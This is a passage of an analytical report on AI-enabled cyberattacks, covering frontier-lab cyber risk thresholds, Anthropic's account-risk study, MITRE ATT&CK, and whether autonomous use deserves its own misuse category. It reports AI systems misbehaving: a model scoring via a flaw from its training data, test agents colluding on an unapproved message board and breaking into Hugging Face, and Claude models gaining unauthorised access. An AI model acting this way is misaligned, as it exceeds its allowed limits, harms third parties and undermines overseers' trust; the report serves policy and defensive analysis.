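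Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into an attack that gained control outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

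OpenAI also cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but it suspects the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two zero-days while doing so.

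The outside evidence is more mixed. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Whether this meets the definition as written is debatable. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's own test involved only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results cover more products, but not the best-defended ones. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened", a term the Forum would like companies to define. The definition requires exploits "without human intervention", but OpenAI's public explanation of the designation is somewhat softer, describing a model that works "without a person guiding each step".

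The designation still seems reasonable as a cautious judgement, because waiting until a model had broken into many critical systems would defeat the purpose of a threshold. But the published evidence mainly supports the zero-day half of the definition and contains little about new strategies. In under two days, Astra did alone what only a few expert teams can do, which is automation for those teams but a new capability for almost everyone else.

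Even at the Critical level, OpenAI judges the danger partly by how much work a model saves an attacker. It assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed in scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems, and a major intrusion into international finance.

### After the Critical designation

At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and its policy is to halt development until it has specified them.

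OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, but it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Whether this met the commitment to halt depends on when Astra became Critical. OpenAI formally designated it Critical only on 1 September, and declared the new safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. The company therefore controls when its strictest rule begins to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 text, had already argued that the policy committed OpenAI to little because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

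In the 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company promised to revise the document and called for an approach that "extends beyond" it. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definitions, and it does not appear to have published a new version since. OpenAI's practice has changed more than its definitions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

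The designation had clearer effects on access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI planned to extend access later to defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The table shows OpenAI's figures for how often Astra completed different kinds of security work with and without that access.

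| Type of request | Default version | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These limits mainly affect exploit writing and simulated attacks, where attackers' and defenders' work overlaps most. A defender without special access loses nearly all of Astra's help with this work, while an attacker may still get some. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI has further safeguards that could block the answer or detect the repeated attempts.

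Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI gave another Critical rating on 5 November, to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for approved security professionals. Later that month, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, in an assessment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved AISI's Zero Energy range in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and at a lower cost. That difference would matter to an attacker, but the rating can't distinguish between the two models because Critical is the highest level.

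### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's 2024 policy had one cyber level for autonomous attacks and another for helping human attackers. By February 2026, the company had replaced both with a single level. According to the definition quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches this level by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

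This wording applies however the model causes the harm, so a thousand familiar attacks and one new attack count equally if they add the same expected damage. Autonomy matters only if it adds to the harm, so an agent that attacked a few poorly defended websites by itself would not reach the level. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate expected harm, a problem that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

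Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its policy covers three:

- *Cyber 1:* a model automatically breaks into a large company's network that follows the best security practices, from beginning to end.
- *Cyber 2:* a model finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and fix them.
- *Cyber 3:* criminals use a model for long-running frauds and scams on a scale that causes widespread economic damage.

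Cyber 3 is almost entirely about automation, since criminals already run such scams by hand. Cyber 2 is closer to new capability, but it also depends on how quickly defenders find and fix flaws. If they get faster, a model that would have crossed the threshold one year might not cross it the next.

Meta's framework also tests whether a model "uniquely" enables one of these outcomes. The test keeps Meta from restricting a model for help that attackers can easily get elsewhere. If it were applied strictly, though, companies with equally capable models could all avoid restricting them, because no single model would uniquely enable the attack. The test works for Cyber 3 only if the scale of the fraud counts as part of the outcome, because no model is unique in making fraud possible.

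OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, though OpenAI itself judges whether the change meaningfully increases risk.

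Anthropic's approach was looser. The Forum's comparison quotes its concern as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with new chains of zero-days as one example. This wording covers both kinds of uplift. But Anthropic's policy at the time called for investigating and testing for this ability, and attached no fixed safeguards to it. For biological weapons, Anthropic had committed to specific protections once a model crossed the threshold. The Forum lists Anthropic's cyber entry beside OpenAI's thresholds, which makes the two look more alike than they were.

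A company can still limit access without a formal threshold, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview only to selected companies. But outsiders then have no agreed point at which they can say the company should have acted.

The table shows how each policy mixes the two kinds of uplift. The wording comes from the Forum's February comparison, and companies may have revised it since.

| Company and level | Automation | New capability |
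|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations or removes other bottlenecks | Possibly, if the model discovers zero-days |
| OpenAI, Critical | Needs no human intervention | Zero-days in many hardened systems, or new strategies |
| Google DeepMind | Any help that adds severe expected harm | The same |
| Meta | Automated break-ins at well-protected companies; fraud at scale | Zero-days exploited before defenders can fix them |
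| Anthropic | Automates sophisticated destructive attacks | New chains of zero-days |
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person automate exploits | Lets that person discover new, high-value flaws |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws | Helps a well-resourced expert develop new strategies against hardened targets |

Microsoft's highest level covers the case that OpenAI's definition handles badly, in which experts use AI to devise a new method and do much of the work themselves. Very different events can trigger this level. A novice who can suddenly exploit major flaws would probably call for different defences than an elite team with a new strategy.

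### Volume without novelty

A risk threshold that counted only new attack methods would have missed most of the harm attackers did with AI in 2026. ARTEX runs existing security tools, and exploit_agent attacked flaws that already had fixes. OpenAI's High level avoids this problem in principle, because a model that can automate the exploitation of publicly known flaws (n-days) may qualify even if it never finds an unknown one (a zero-day).

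However, OpenAI also sets a high bar for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the SaferAI model, ransomware gangs without AI did about $102 million of damage a year to smaller companies. Their attacks would have to increase almost 2,000-fold to do $200 billion. A hundredfold increase would do about $10 billion of damage a year, which is still far below the bar. OpenAI notes that its other safeguards also address smaller harms, so it would not necessarily ignore such an increase. But its strictest rules concern catastrophes, and a higher volume of attacks may cause harm through thousands of incidents that are each too small to count as a catastrophe.

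The conditions about well-protected targets create another gap. Many victims of automated attacks have poor security, like the owners of the FortiGate firewalls with weak passwords. A model that failed against every hardened network but could break into neglected ones for a few cents each would not be Critical under OpenAI's definition. It could be High, because automating attacks on hardened targets is only one example of removing a bottleneck. But tests that use only hardened targets, though good at detecting rare abilities, would miss what this model can do.

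### Automation without much danger

The opposite mistake would be to restrict every model that automates part of an attack. A threshold that counted any saving of effort would cover much of the ordinary software that security professionals use, as well as a coding assistant that saved a criminal an hour of debugging. Nearly every capable model would cross it, so the company would learn very little when one did.

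Companies mostly avoid this by comparing a model with existing tools, but the comparison can mislead. Even a modest new model could now seem to add a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, which OpenAI gives as an example of a baseline. Amazon's baseline is publicly available help, which can miss a long run of small improvements.

A threshold for automation could be based on quantities instead. A company could measure how many ordinary, imperfectly defended networks one operator can break into in a week with a new model, and what each success costs. It could then compare the results with those for older models and conventional tools. A tenfold increase, for example, could require stronger safeguards even if every method was familiar. AISI measures part of this by tracking cost per success on its ranges, though its newest range has strong defences and its tests have no human operator.

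Even that threshold would be incomplete, because total harm also depends on how many people use the model for attacks and whom they target. A company can learn some of this from the accounts it bans, but mostly after the model's release.

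## Should autonomous use be a category of misuse of its own?

The GTG-1002 campaign and exploit_agent worried investigators mainly because agents did so much of the work. The methods were familiar, so anyone who classified attacks only by method would put both cases alongside thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers could respond in three ways:

- *Create a separate category.* Attacks in which an agent chooses and executes the steps would get their own entries in catalogues, safety policies and laws.
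- *Record a degree of autonomy for every case.* An attack would stay under its usual heading, such as ransomware or espionage, and investigators would also note how much the agent did and decided by itself.
- *Give autonomy no special treatment.* Investigators would classify attacks by method and harm, and an agent would count as one more tool.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Much of the case for treating autonomy separately comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done with Claude and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics then in the catalogue and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Verizon's study of rare techniques drew on eleven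 months of the same data.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to help write malware, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines.

The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clearly the user meant harm, technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, and efforts to avoid detection |
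| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here concerns the model's ability to help, not flaws in the victim's software.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to notice someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim yet. Such a person might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60 instead of zero. As they acknowledge, however, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It therefore can't replace an estimate of expected harm.

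The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, use of Claude to look for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

Two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were only weakly related to the score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the total, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users had help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20.

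GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and several low-risk accounts used more techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was so dangerous because of its scaffold, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to try next. ATT&CK had no entry for this, so they propose new categories, cutting across the existing ones, for orchestration, an agent's choice of targets, and attack steps taken without human direction.

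### Does the score support that conclusion?

A score of 100 requires full marks in all three parts, but none of them measures orchestration by itself. GTG-1002 could have earned most of its points for being a capable group that Anthropic linked to a state, for using an agentic coding tool, and for breaking into government systems. A state team that broke into the same systems with Claude Code, but directed every step by hand, might have scored nearly as high. To isolate the effect of the scaffold, the researchers would have to compare attackers who had similar skills and similar victims, some using such a scaffold and some not.

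The method also gives the most interface points to programmatic access and agentic coding tools, so the scoring itself would account for part of any finding that agent users are riskier. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found statistically indistinguishable risk profiles among people who used only the chat interface, only programmatic access or only agentic tools.

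That result makes the circularity less of a problem, but it raises a problem for the larger argument. If autonomy made attackers much more dangerous, people with access to an agent should score higher, especially since the method gives them extra points. The most likely explanation is that most of them used Claude Code as an assistant and told it what to do next. Having an agent is therefore a poor sign of autonomous use, and a category based on the type of tool would mostly include people who don't use it autonomously.

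The weak correlation with skill is also hard to interpret, because Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools. A novice whose agent runs advanced tools may look like an expert. Grading errors like this usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. If 60% of the variation in each measure reflected real differences and the rest were error, a true correlation of 0.47 would appear as 0.28.

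Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to check whether it was driving their rankings. The top six accounts kept the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. But skill is one of four factors that share 35 threat points in a 100-point score. If the four count equally, skill is worth fewer than nine points, so removing it could have changed the rankings only slightly.

The sample has the same weakness as Verizon's, since it includes only people Anthropic caught using Claude. The company also left out accounts whose activity it couldn't describe in enough detail. The rise from 33% to 56% is far too large to be chance if the two halves of the year had similar numbers of accounts, but Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. A small change in scores can also sharply raise the share of accounts above a cut-off if many were just below it.

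The link between lateral movement and risk has a similar weakness. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight.

The study shows that counting techniques is a bad way to find dangerous attackers. One state team that used fewer techniques than several low-risk users is enough to establish this. The evidence that orchestration is the missing factor is much weaker, since it comes largely from a single campaign.

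### How MITRE has responded

Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK. By the time they published in June 2026, MITRE had released version 19. The security company SCYTHE notes that version 19 included GTG-1002, an AI-orchestrated campaign.

MITRE's entry for the campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, not 30. Anthropic mentions logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and compressing stolen data, but MITRE lists none of these. The number of techniques counted in an attack therefore depends partly on who counts them, which is another reason not to judge attackers by that number.

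Nearly all the entries describe an ordinary action and then add that the attackers used Claude Code for it. Under Account Discovery, for example, MITRE records that Claude Code searched databases for accounts with high privileges. Two entries, one for obtaining access to an AI system and one for generating content, concern AI more directly. MITRE mentions in its introduction to the campaign that there was little human involvement, but has no entry for this.

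The October version added more techniques that involve AI, but MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention a general category for orchestration. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing the matter with MITRE, so MITRE could still add one.

MITRE seems to be adding AI to its existing scheme where it fits. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains why: the catalogue covers behaviour rather than particular tools, and AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. MITRE's separate ATLAS framework mainly covers attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds deceptive instructions to an organisation's chatbot, which is a different problem from an AI agent breaking into an ordinary company.

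MITRE's caution is practical because a defender reading network records can see a scan or a stolen password but can't see whether a person or a model decided on it. Still, ATT&CK includes activities that victims can't observe, such as writing an exploit on the attacker's own machine. AI companies can see orchestration, so an entry for it could be useful to them.

### Autonomy in California and New York law

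Some lawmakers have already made autonomy a separate test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". That includes the risk of a model carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but only if a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

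For cyberattacks, this part of the definition therefore requires both autonomy and enormous harm. An attack that caused $2 billion of damage would count if an agent carried it out alone, but would not clearly count if a criminal gang directed the model step by step. The damage threshold applies to each incident separately, so it would also exclude a thousand autonomous attacks that each cost $1 million, even though they would add up to $1 billion.

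New York's RAISE Act used a slightly different test when the legislature passed it in 2025. It covered acts that a model carried out without meaningful human intervention and that would be crimes if a person committed them. The threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition close to California's, including the threshold of 50 people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

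The word "meaningful" will be hard to apply. In one of Anthropic's examples from GTG-1002, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the agent's findings before approving an attack. That could count as meaningful oversight because the operator was able to refuse, or it could be a formality if he approved everything. If lawmakers attach heavier duties or penalties to the absence of oversight, people will have a reason to add an approval button that somebody presses without reading the findings.

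Both laws regulate developers. They are precedents for asking AI companies to prepare for autonomous attacks, but they don't define a new crime for people who launch such attacks.

### Arguments for a separate category

Agents can finish an intrusion before a security team decides how to respond to the first alert. Supporters of a separate category can argue that defenders need to plan for this and won't if official statistics count the attack as ordinary password theft. But autonomy is only a rough indicator of speed, which investigators could record directly. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes without any AI, and an attacker can tell an agent to work slowly.

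Scale is a better argument for a separate category. Someone who has to direct every intrusion can run only a few at once, and that limit disappears when agents make the decisions. Spam and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) already let one person attack millions, but an agent can also tailor each attack to its victim.

Autonomous attacks also need fewer people, and people can refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police. Suppose each member of a group has a 5% chance per year of exposing it. The chance of exposure in a year is about 40% for a group of ten and 10% for a group of two. This matters for states as well as criminals, because an agency that needs fewer staff for an illegal operation has fewer potential whistleblowers.

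A good reply to this argument is that an attacker who replaces nine accomplices with a commercial model gives an AI company a record of nearly everything he does, and the company can refuse to help, close the account or call the police. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 that way. The reply fails if the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machine, where nobody else sees the requests. The argument therefore depends on which model the attacker used as well as how autonomous it was.

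Agents may also leave different signs from human attackers. Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, draws on Anthropic's study to argue that defenders should look at the sequence and timing of actions, because each technique may look normal by itself. Guru and colleagues are developing ways to detect multistep autonomous activity, which they say doesn't fit neatly into ATT&CK. This is a strong reason to describe agent behaviour in detail, but a weaker reason for a single category, since a careful agent that imitates a person's pace would belong in the category and still leave few of these signs.

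### Arguments against

Automated attacks are decades old, and nobody needed a general category of "autonomous misuse" for worms or botnets. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a worm that spread across the early internet without further instructions. Later programs automatically searched for badly protected devices and added them to a botnet. Security analysts described how these programs spread and what they did. ATT&CK, for example, lists a botnet as a type of infrastructure an attacker can acquire.

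Comparing an autonomous agent to a worm is useful but incomplete, and defenders who relied on the comparison would expect too much from each fix. A worm normally tries only the methods its author gave it, so fixing one flaw can stop it everywhere. If one method fails, an agent can look for another. An agent with five independent approaches that each work 20% of the time has a 67% chance of getting in, and fixing one of the flaws lowers that only to 59%.

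Another objection is that the techniques are already known. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues in a talk listed on MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* page that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years and new technology creates an illusion of change. Prophet Security's *The Truth About AI Cyber Attacks* reports the view that AI attackers don't require a new version of ATT&CK. Prophet Security sells security products, but Google's account of attacks in 2026 supports the basic point.

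When an attack uses known techniques, known defences still work against each step. Whether anyone should also record how the steps fit together is a separate question. A list of 26 familiar techniques describes what GTG-1002 did, but leaves out that one operator could approve in minutes what an agent had spent hours preparing.

A third objection is that harm matters more than means. An attack that encrypts a hospital's files and stops it treating patients does the same harm whether a person or an agent carries it out. Google DeepMind replaced its separate level for autonomous attacks with one based on expected harm. However, the law often takes means into account. Many countries punish armed robbery more heavily than unarmed robbery, even if the thief takes the same amount, because a weapon makes worse outcomes more likely. Autonomy could deserve similar attention if it predicts greater harm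 later, but there isn't yet enough data to know whether it does.

The most serious problem with a separate category is that it has no clear boundary. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies. AI generated and executed about 75% of the remote commands, according to TechRadar's report on an investigation by the security company Gambit. The wider campaign also hit a water utility, where, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, AI models carried out core parts of the intrusion and helped the attacker target the equipment that controls physical processes.

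WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for water companies, describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous". MITRE calls the Mexican breach "AI-assisted" and GTG-1002 "AI-orchestrated", although Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002. That figure and the percentage for the Mexican breach measure different things, so they can't show that one attack was more autonomous than the other, and any cut-off between them would be arbitrary.

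Google's wording suggests that autonomy is a matter of degree. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company expects attackers to move "further along the autonomous scale". A scale also suits attackers who are still experimenting. Help Net Security reports that a Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act, but never got beyond trying to build it. A yes-or-no category can't show that the group was seeking autonomy but had not yet achieved any.

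Recording the degree of autonomy therefore seems better than either alternative for most purposes. For each stage of an attack, investigators could note whether a person or an agent did the work, who decided to continue, and how long the agent went without a human decision. They should also note how they know, and would often need to write "unknown". In the ARTEX attacks, for instance, the operators could have intervened at any time, and victims' records probably wouldn't show whether they did. Some of the evidence would be available only to AI companies.

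A single number for autonomy would be misleading because agents can be autonomous in different ways. An agent might work alone for six hours sorting stolen files, or it might launch an exploit without approval, and only in the second case does it decide whether to attack anyone.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows why autonomy and misuse need to be distinguished. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it.

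In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

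OpenAI had set up a hacking test, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured tests.

Misuse normally means that a person uses a system for a harmful purpose. By that definition the Hugging Face break-in was not misuse, although its agents had more control over the choice of victim than those in GTG-1002 or exploit_agent. A category called "autonomous attacks" would group the break-in with crimes, which need largely different remedies. Closing accounts and arresting operators can stop an attacker who uses an agent. To prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, developers need better isolation of their tests, closer monitoring, and models that stay within the limits of a task.

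*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) describes US government guidance that already separates incidents in which someone instructed an agent to attack from those in which no one did. Parnes argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The concern is fair because a victim has to remove the intruder in either case and may not learn for days whether anyone instructed the agent to attack.

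Some cases will fall in between. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. An operator might also order one attack and find that his agent has carried out another. Investigators could deal with both cases by recording what the person intended separately from what the agent did on its own.

### The three options applied

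| Case | Separate category | Degree of autonomy recorded | No special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unclear, because people approved the major steps | Agent did most of the work for hours at a time; people chose targets and approved exploitation | State espionage with known techniques |
| exploit_agent | Included, at least for building and launching exploits | No approval between comparing a fix and launching an exploit; later stages unknown | Attacks on n-days |
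| Hugging Face | Included as an autonomous attack, excluded as misuse | Agents chose the victim and the steps; nobody ordered the attack | Unauthorised access during a test |

*Detection* by victims would change least. The techniques are familiar in all three cases, so existing alarms for stolen passwords or unusual scans are still useful whichever option people choose. Detailed records of autonomy would help defenders add rules for combinations of events. For example, a company might ignore a new login, a scan and a database search on different days, but investigate if all three happened within two minutes.

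AI companies have more to gain from distinguishing these cases, because they can look for different signs in each. GTG-1002 split its work into tasks that looked harmless separately, so Anthropic had to connect them. A company whose model was helping exploit_agent could have looked for repeated comparisons of old and new code followed by attempts to run an exploit. OpenAI could have looked for communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated. A single detection rule for "autonomous use" would be unlikely to catch all of these.

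*Statistics* would change a great deal. Suppose investigators record 100 attacks: 40 without agents, 50 in which an agent works between human approvals, and 10 in which an agent needs no approval. Autonomous attacks make up 10% of the total under a strict definition and 60% under a loose one. If the definition changed from one year to the next, the figures could show a sixfold increase that never happened. Recording the degree of autonomy would let researchers apply either definition later, whereas giving autonomy no special treatment would hide a real increase.

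Existing statistics don't solve this. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor that labels AI events as incidents or hazards. Its explanation for the Mexican case is that AI was used to build attack tools and guide the attack. Someone counting such entries would learn that AI was involved, but not how often a person had to step in. They would also need a record of intent to keep the Hugging Face case out of the total for criminal attacks.

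Liability depends more on intention than on autonomy. The operators of GTG-1002 approved the exploitation of their victims, so they would be responsible under ordinary computer-crime law. The person who ran exploit_agent was responsible for what it did, whether or not they approved each exploit. An American court convicted Morris over his worm, although the worm chose which machines to attack and caused more damage than he had intended, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

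A separate category could still matter for sentencing, or for the duties of people who publish attack frameworks. ARTEX's developer said he had meant it for authorised testing, and a law restricting every autonomous attack tool would also restrict people who use such tools legally. Courts would probably learn more from what a developer knew about the tool's users and what precautions he took than from whether the tool was autonomous.

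Hugging Face is the hardest of the three cases because there was no criminal operator. Criminal laws against hacking usually require somebody to have intended the unauthorised access, so a prosecutor would have difficulty finding a defendant. A civil claim that the developer had failed to contain its test would be more natural. Details of the agents' autonomy would help a court decide whether the developer could have foreseen the attack and when somebody should have stopped it. California's definition of catastrophic risk has a separate entry for models that evade their developer's control, which fits this kind of event better than misuse does. However, that entry has the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and no public account of the break-in suggests harm on that scale.
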